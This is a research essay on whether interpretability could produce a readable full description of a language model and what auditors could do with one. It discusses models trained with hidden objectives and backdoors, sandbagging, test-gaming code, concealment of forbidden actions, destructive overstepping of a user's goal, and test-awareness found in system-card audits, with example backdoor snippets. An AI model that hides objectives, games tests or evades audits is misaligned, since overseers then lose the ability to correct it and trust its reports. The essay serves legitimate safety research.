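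The labels leave out the connections, though, and neurons in different layers of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs. If only ten connections mattered for each pole, at one line each, they would add 33 million lines and make the description nearly as long as Linux. A hundred per pole would add 330 million lines. Anthropic's tiny one-layer model needed about 15% of its virtual weights to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.1. That share of 1.3 trillion would be about 200 billion connections, six times the number of weights in Qwen3-32B, and attention heads would add more.

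Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce a multi-terabyte file to a paragraph. They are surely right, but programmers don't expect to reduce source code to a paragraph either. Because the parts of Linux are separable, thousands of people can work on it even though probably none of them has read all of it.

What the description leaves out also matters. If 3% of Qwen3-32B's neuron poles stayed unexplained, roughly the share in Cammarata's audit, that would be 98,304 poles, or 1,536 per layer. The model would also use unexplained neurons constantly. Even in the smaller Qwen3-14B, 3% of the neurons that inneratom-ai found necessary for each token would be about 5,600 neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that simplified explanations lose rare cases, which are often the risky ones. If the unexplained poles mostly handle such cases, 3% understates how much is missing.

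### Can the facts go in a table?

A spellchecker has a short program and a long dictionary, and a programmer can understand the program without reading the dictionary. Perhaps a language model's facts could likewise go in a table, leaving only a short algorithm to read.

Putting the facts in a table would greatly reduce how much people have to read, because they could look up entries as they do in a dictionary. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so if each of Qwen3-32B's 32.8 billion weights holds one bit of knowledge, that knowledge would fill about 5.5 billion words, 110 times as many as the labels. Reading all 5.5 billion words would take one person over 180 working years.

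The MLP layers are the obvious place to look for the table, since Geva and colleagues proposed reading each neuron as a key and a value. In Qwen3-32B these layers hold about 25.2 billion of the 31.2 billion weights that Partimus counts outside the embedding tables. Research on arithmetic shows that they don't contain only facts, and even if they did, the remaining six billion weights would be a lot to read.

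Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of a model's activations with those from another prompt to see which parts affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

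The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron fired for every pair of numbers. One fired on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and its output raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Here is an invented example of how such rules can find an answer:

```
if 150 <= a - b <= 180:  add 2 to every answer from 150 to 180
if 140 <= a - b <= 160:  add 2 to every answer from 140 to 160
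if a - b ends in 8:      add 2 to every answer ending in 8
```

For 226 − 68, the right answer, 158, gets 6 points. No other number gets more than 4.

Each of these rules could be a row in a table, with a key and a value, but no single row contains the answer, which comes from adding together the rows that fire. Factual recall can have a similar problem. In the Dallas prompt, one lookup ("Texas") supplied the key for another ("Austin"). A table could hold facts that nothing else in the model uses as a step, but researchers would have to trace the connections to identify them. A table can therefore store some of the description well, but what remains is not a short algorithm that people can read by itself.

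### Skills made of many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They tried to sort the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation into types, such as neurons that fire when the first number is even, and succeeded with 91%. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if the sums that activated it had a 60% overlap with those the rule predicted.

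Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums they should help with by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules apparently made up for much of the loss. The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. When the model got a sum wrong, it had slightly more relevant neurons than usual, but their combined effect favored the right answer less strongly. Predicting which sums the model gets wrong therefore requires knowing how strong the rules are, as well as what they are.

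"Subtract b from a" would be a short and clear description of the model, but wrong, because it would give the right answer even when the model doesn't. A faithful description has to include the model's rules, and there are thousands of them for simple sums with numbers up to 1,000. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar set of parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The rules may partly reflect how these models read numbers. All four models combine several digits into one token, and Nikankin and colleagues say that a model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed some that people don't find natural.

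A model may use different methods for different examples of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of the same task can share few connections and perform badly on each other's examples. It proposes first grouping examples by how the model processes them, then looking for circuits.

None of this rules out a readable program. Programmers often maintain old software full of special cases, and they can read it, although it takes them a long time. Overlapping rules make a description much longer and harder to divide into parts, which strengthens the argument from length. They also mean we shouldn't expect to find a neat algorithm just because the task has one.

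### When several explanations fit

A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how two explanations can fit equally well. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines six parts using "exclusive or":

```
v1 = x2
v2 = x1
v3 = x1
v4 = x1 ^ x2
v5 = x1 ^ x2
v6 = x2 ^ x2
output = v1 ^ v2 ^ v3 ^ v4 ^ v5 ^ v6
```

The output is always x2, because everything else cancels out. The part v1 gives the same output by itself on every possible input, and so do v2 and v4 together. A researcher who found only v1 would say that the network copies x2 and ignores x1, while one who found only v2 and v4 would say that it mixes the two inputs and then removes x1.

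Neither circuit describes the whole network, though. Switching off v2 in the full network changes its output to x1 ^ x2, which can't be predicted from the circuit that contains only v1. The six lines above describe the whole network unambiguously. Non-uniqueness is therefore mainly a problem for partial explanations.

Researchers still have to decide what the parts mean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation for some toy models. Several circuits passed the usual tests, as did several interpretations of them and several ways of matching an algorithm to the network. Decompilers have a milder version of this problem, since many source programs can produce the same binary. If two descriptions make the same predictions about every input and every change to the network, choosing between them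 is largely a matter of style.

The best evidence that different circuits can be equivalent comes from an experiment by Makou and colleagues. They ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models doing a copying task, in which a model sees "A B C D", then later "A B C", and has to write "D". Some runs used common tokens and others used rare ones. The search found 75 circuits with different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger.

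When the researchers tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, they found no reliable sign of the separate machinery for rare words that the models had seemed to have. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different circuits, apparently because the search picked different connections from a set of interchangeable ones.

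To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The method correctly found two computations. In the copying result, it may still have missed differences at particular token positions or inside a component, because the circuits didn't distinguish these.

Non-uniqueness is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first seems, provided researchers test circuits strictly. But many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, not just the connections the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In some published circuits, much of the success may come from connections that the explanations don't mention.

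### Is the search too hard?

A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ sets of neurons that could form a circuit. Nobody can try them all, so finding circuits depends on whether a shortcut exists.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of circuit discovery in networks made of MLP layers probably have no fast general method. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on even one input is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found one. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is thought to be harder still. The problem remains hard in networks with fewer layers, and when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

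The toy network shows how a simple search can fail. Suppose a program removes one part at a time and stops when every further removal would change the output. It can remove v6, which is always 0. It then stops with five parts left, because removing any one of them would change the output, even though v1 alone would be enough.

These are worst-case results, however. Engineers regularly solve large examples of NP-hard problems because real cases often have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have such structure too, although they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also identify some useful problems that computers can solve quickly, such as finding which neurons fire on one set of inputs but not on another, or finding a working circuit with at least one part it can't do without. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for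 Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) needs computation that grows with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. This is manageable, but the method doesn't necessarily find the smallest circuits.

A complete description doesn't need the smallest circuits, because it can keep every part. Computational hardness matters more when someone wants to shorten the description or prove that a shorter version agrees with the network on every input.

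Hadad and colleagues have made some progress on such proofs. They connect the full network and a circuit to the same input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The proof covers a continuous range of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph. They did this for vision models that are standard in verification research. Circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

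This would be much harder to do for a large language model. Guaranteeing that no single part of the circuit is unnecessary can require a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of parts. For Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million MLP neurons, that is about 2.7 trillion checks, each of them a difficult proof. A weaker guarantee, which identifies just one part that the circuit needs, would take about 21 checks. But proving that nothing important is missing from a large model's description looks infeasible for now.

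### Concepts without names

In a passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron for the righteous feeling of finding that a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. He says neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common his team has found. English has no word for this feeling, but most people will recognise it from the description. Cammarata's own wording is 17 words long, slightly more than the label length assumed above.

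Other concepts may be harder to put into words. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can tell. A driver may not be able to explain why they chose one parking space over the next, because many small influences added up. A variable in a network could also combine many small influences. Even in arithmetic, which people understand completely, Nikankin and colleagues could not classify 9% of the important neurons, or about 290 for each operation, and they saw no clear pattern in the ones they examined.

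Programmers can work with a variable called `tmp3` if they know how the program calculates and uses it. They need a definition, and a familiar name is a convenient way to give one. Nanda and colleagues recognised the sines and cosines in the modular addition network because mathematicians had developed Fourier analysis long before. Someone who didn't know Fourier analysis might have concluded that the network's concepts were beyond human understanding. Researchers may have to invent some mathematics to describe language models, and readers would have to learn it.

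The argument is strongest for variables whose shortest accurate definition is a long list of weights and exceptions. People could write that definition down, but it wouldn't help them understand anything. Nobody knows how many such variables a large model has.

### Reasons to expect success

None of these objections rules out a full description. Together they suggest that a faithful one would be very long, and that proving it complete would be extremely hard. There are also arguments that the task is easier than it looks:

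| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Models handle text they have never seen. A list of memorised cases couldn't do that. | Models contain structure to find. | The structure may not be readable. |
| Recurrence | Similar circuits appear in different models. Accidents of training would rarely repeat. | Work on one model helps with the next. | Most known examples are simple. |
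| Full access | Researchers can record and change every number in a network, unlike in a brain. | They can test any explanation. | There are too many combinations to test. |
| Mutual constraint | The parts are connected. Each explained part rules out some explanations of its neighbours. | The work gets easier as it goes on. | Mistakes spread too. |
| Automation | Reading a model takes a huge amount of labour. AI systems can do it cheaply. | Length is not a barrier. | Somebody has to check the results. |

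The argument from generalisation starts from the sound premise that Qwen3-32B must use regularities in language. It can't have stored a separate answer for every possible text, because there are vastly more possible texts than it has weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.

The prospect of a full source-like description is much less certain. Compression often makes things harder to read, as it does in a zip file. The arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B also generalise to many sums without forming a single neat algorithm. On the other side, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a model had a short explanation, it might be possible to make the model itself far smaller. This has happened with small networks, as when Huang and colleagues reduced a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character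 to a three-line program. A network's size is therefore not good evidence that it has no short program, but nobody has found a comparable reduction for a language model.

There is direct evidence that circuits recur across models. Makou and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John is consistent across Pythia models of different sizes. Researchers have also found the same kind of subject-verb agreement circuit for different languages in Gemma 2B. "Successor heads", which turn an item into the next in a sequence (such as Monday into Tuesday), appear in several families of models. This makes it unlikely that every new model has to be deciphered from scratch. But these are common, simple tasks, and researchers tend to look for circuits they already know. Two networks can also learn the same task in different ways, as the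 Clock and the Pizza show.

Full access to the network is the clearest advantage over neuroscience, but researchers still can't test every combination of neurons. On a single prompt, switching off each of Qwen3-32B's MLP neurons in turn takes 1.6 million runs. Switching off every pair takes 1.3 trillion, and every group of three takes about 7 × 10¹⁷. At a million runs a second, the pairs would take about 16 days and the groups of three about 23,000 years, so researchers need good guesses about which combinations matter.

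Those guesses could come from the parts of a network that are already understood. In the essay that thezvi quotes, Cammarata compares understanding a network to solving a crossword, where each answer gives letters for others. He suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls this highly speculative. A wrong answer also gives wrong letters. Suppose that explaining a neuron requires correct labels for its 20 main inputs, and that 95% of labels are correct. All 20 will be correct only 36% of the time. Clashes between neighbouring labels can reveal mistakes, so success depends on whether errors are easier to notice than to pass on. Researchers haven't yet measured whether labelling gets more accurate as more of a network is labelled.

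Automation is the best answer to the length argument. AI agents can already write millions of labels, and they could write millions of lines of code too. But people must be able to check a source-like description, and they can check only a sample. A random check of 1,000 of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million labels would let them estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points. If ten of those 3.3 million labels concealed something dangerous, though, the sample would have only about a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

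## What could an auditor do with readable source?

An auditor who can't read everything has to decide where to look. AI auditors already do this, because models are only partly readable. To test how well it works, researchers have planted secrets in models and challenged others to find them.

### Games with planted secrets

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about 52 invented errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these errors and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

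Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data. This suggests that talking to a model isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the training data included the documents describing the errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested AI auditors on a model with a planted motive. Auditors with natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, sometimes succeeded without the training data but usually failed.

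Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each one using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used either weaker or stronger training to stop the model from admitting to it. Combining these options produced 56 models. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

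| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The audited model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The audited model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The audited model continues replies that begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Software adds an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

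The three best tools used a second language model to write varied prompts, and none of them looked inside the audited model. The five tools that did look inside, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to admit their faults, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Honesty steering did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

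Some failures had more to do with the auditor than with the tool, because correct labels don't help an auditor who can't work out what they imply. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed it up.

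Planted secrets may also be easier to find than problems that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow subject biases its activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject.

Auditors may also lack the access or time for the best methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors didn't train sparse autoencoders because doing so for every model would have taken too long. The rules also didn't allow them to compare the models with the originals. The researchers disagree about how much sparse autoencoders would have helped.

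### Using neurons in an audit

An auditor who reads a model's own neurons doesn't have to train a second network. Shone and Dunlap tested this approach in the second part of their study, published in November 2026. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons relevant to a safety problem, using the texts that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the words that the neuron's output promotes.

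These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. An auditor who already has good labelled examples should therefore probably train a classifier. Neurons are more useful for a problem nobody has collected examples of yet.

Shone and Dunlap also looked for behaviours added by fine-tuning, by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of their test models had backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden behaviour. Others had picked up a trait from text that seemed unrelated to it. The researchers report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and they built auditing methods that find the new behaviour from the weights. This is a real use of weight introspection,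 because an auditor who has labelled the original model's neurons can reuse the labels and doesn't have to guess which prompt will set off the behaviour.

Programmers do something similar with "diff" tools, which show only the lines that have changed between two versions of a program. As Anthropic points out in a post on comparing models, no programmer would reread a million lines to approve an update that changed 50. Fine-tuning can change almost every weight slightly, so comparing the raw numbers isn't much use. An auditor has to compare parts that somebody can interpret. The comparison also reveals only what fine-tuning added, so it misses any problem that was already in the original model.

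The study's most striking results are about "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes how Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that other people had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. On a standard set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy had dropped towards chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

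The methods with the best scores on the standard test worked like a backdoor. They made certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity, which disrupted how the model calculated the answer but didn't remove the knowledge. With other methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of neurons (a few dozen out of about 460,000, according to Inc. Russia) recovered lost answers, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing.

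The researchers discovered from output probabilities that the knowledge was still there, which didn't require reading the weights. By reading the neurons, they learned why the standard test had been misleading and how easily someone with the weights could undo the training. They didn't test whether the recovered knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack.

Amodei has suggested that developers might be able to find out what dangerous knowledge models contain by looking inside them. These results show why that would be useful, but the researchers already had a list of questions and answers. An auditor with full source could look for dangerous knowledge that nobody had thought to ask about.

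### What interpretability added before release

Developers now use interpretability in the checks they describe in system cards, which they publish with new models. In most of the published cases, behavioural tests found the problem and interpretability helped explain it. For example, tests of Claude Mythos 5 found that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's system card says interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. "Aware" presumably means that representations of breaking a rule were active. This matters for fixing the problem, because a model that doesn't represent a rule needs different training from one that represents it and breaks it anyway.

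In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to identify cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. They confirmed the cases with other methods. A good test result is weaker evidence if the model might behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

*Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's activations often showed signs of concealment during forbidden actions even when its written reasoning didn't. But in a 24-hour round of tests before the model's internal release, a team that included interpretability researchers missed its most concerning behaviours.

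In research, too, behavioural tests often reveal a problem before interpretability helps explain it. Experiments had already shown that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance and, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a "misaligned persona" direction that was more active in such models, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by steering along it. They hope that monitoring such directions during training will give an early warning, which would let developers detect a problem before it appeared in behavioural tests.

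Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing networks completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what caused this behaviour. These priorities are reasonable, but they leave fewer people at a leading laboratory working towards full source.

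### What would the full source add?

The main advantage of full source is that an auditor could find behaviour without having to trigger it. Here is an invented backdoor in readable form:

```
if phrase == SECRET and task == "write code":
    score["insecure_version"] += 8
```

If the secret trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random sequence has about one chance in 3 × 10²³ of matching it, so no practical amount of random testing would find it. Someone reading the source could find it by searching for everything that raises the score of insecure code, then working backwards to the conditions. Real backdoors are unlikely to be this tidy, because training could spread the same rule over hundreds of lines.

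Ordinary software shows that even tidy code can fool its readers. In 2003 somebody slipped these lines into a copy of the source code for Linux:

```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
    retval = -EINVAL;
```

This code sets the user's identity number to 0, which gives them full control of the computer. It looks like a routine check for an invalid request, but it uses `=`, which changes a value in the C language, instead of `==`, which compares two. Developers caught it because the copy didn't match their main records. They then read the code and saw what it did.

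Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it would add a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He also made it add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who used his compiler to build a new one from the clean source would still get a compiler with both alterations.

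The equivalent danger for a neural network is that an auditor checks a clean description while the company runs weights that do something else. The company could avoid this by running the description instead, but only if it worked well enough to replace the network. Otherwise, the audit depends on the description matching the network, including on inputs nobody has tried.

In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used by many Linux systems. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. The harmful code was inside files that looked like test data, and the script that extracted it was in the released package but not in the public code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

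XZ Utils was open-source software, but the backdoor was in a part that people had little reason to read. If a language model's facts are stored in a table, auditors might likewise check only the algorithm and overlook the table. The case also shows why an audit needs evidence from both the software's behaviour and its source. Freund knew where to look because he had noticed odd behaviour, and he confirmed the attack by reading the files and scripts.

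Full source also wouldn't let an auditor foresee everything a language model will do, partly because the model follows instructions in its input. The auditor could see how the model chooses between conflicting instructions, but not every plan the model might produce in response to a long conversation.

### Can reading a model rule out deception?

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that current research is unlikely to produce a highly reliable way to check whether a superintelligent system is safe, with or without interpretability. Nanda argues against relying on interpretability mainly because its methods make errors, there are no known right answers to compare their results with, and it is hard to prove that something is absent. Detecting deception in one model is a useful result, but a detector that finds none may have missed it.

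A sufficiently intelligent system might recognise and evade behavioural tests, so they aren't a safe alternative. Nanda therefore recommends combining methods, including interpretability, fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming, and honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into revealing bad intentions. He told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes".

How much a second method helps depends on whether it misses the same deceptive models as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models and a probe misses 40%. If their failures are independent, 12% of deceptive models get past both. If every model that gets past the tests also gets past the probe, 30% get past both, and the probe adds nothing. The probe uses activations rather than outputs, so there is some reason to expect it to miss different models, but nobody has measured this on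 models that became deceptive without researchers making them so.

A reply to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* points out that an auditor may also need to convince other people that a model is deceptive. Interpretability could help with this even if behavioural tests raised the suspicion. A developer might dismiss one bad transcript as a fluke, but a mechanism that predicts when the behaviour will recur would be harder to dismiss.

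Full source would answer part of Nanda's argument. A complete and faithful description would include any deceptive mechanism, and researchers could test the description by running it in place of the network. But auditors would still have to recognise the mechanism as deceptive. A model needs code that represents false beliefs to understand a detective novel, so finding such code isn't evidence of bad intent. Auditors would have to work out when the model uses that code on its users, which could depend on thousands of other lines.

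### From description to proof

A proof could cover every input, including those auditors didn't think of. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose letting a neural network learn a task, using AI to extract what it learned as ordinary code, and then proving that the code meets a written specification. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Similarly, factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

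The extraction step has worked only on small networks, such as the recurrent ones decompiled by MIPS, which Tegmark helped develop. Huang and colleagues' transformers had at most about three million weights in their layers, and the extracted programs came without proofs. Specification is another obstacle, because nobody has a formal definition of "doesn't deceive the user" like the one programmers have for a correctly sorted list. Narrower rules, such as never sending a file without permission, are easier to write down, but ordinary software around the model can often enforce those without anyone reading its weights.

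In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) skip the extraction and prove facts about the network itself. They trained tiny transformers to find the largest number in a short list. The main version had one attention head, no MLP layer and fewer than 10,000 weights. Lists of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them is a valid proof of its accuracy, but lists of 20 numbers would give about 10³⁶ inputs, too many to run.

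A shorter proof uses the mechanism, in which the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. This makes it possible to calculate, for each possible largest number, the most attention that smaller numbers could take away, and to check whether the model would still give the right answer. One proof of this kind needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 64³, or about 262,000, instead of 64⁴. Its guarantee is weaker because it assumes the worst case for each part of the calculation, and those worst cases may never occur together.

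The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing a proof on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees. This suggests that an explanation could be judged by whether it shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee much, rather than by anyone's opinion of how readable it is.

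The main obstacle was the small unexplained part of each weight matrix. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and 100 unexplained effects can each change the lead by 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them reducing the lead, by 10 points in total, so it fails. If their directions are random, they overcome the lead in only about one in a thousand cases. In larger networks, such errors also build up from layer to layer.

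The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to replace proofs with heuristic explanations. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the basic idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They describe estimates that, unlike proofs, can be wrong. An estimate starts by assuming that quantities are unrelated, then changes whenever somebody finds a reason they are connected.

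Readable source could help an auditor with Nanda's example, in which a neuron for pointed objects is harmful only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If the first fires on one token in 1,000 and the second on one in 10,000, the starting estimate, which assumes they are independent, is that both fire on one token in 10 million. If the network's connections show that a third neuron activates both, the estimate goes up, even if nobody has seen them fire together. A full source-like description would list those connections.

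Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how likely models with one, two and four layers were to produce outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Methods that extrapolated from the model's activations did better than simple random testing, but importance sampling did best. It chooses inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for that choice. This is a more efficient way of testing a model, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.
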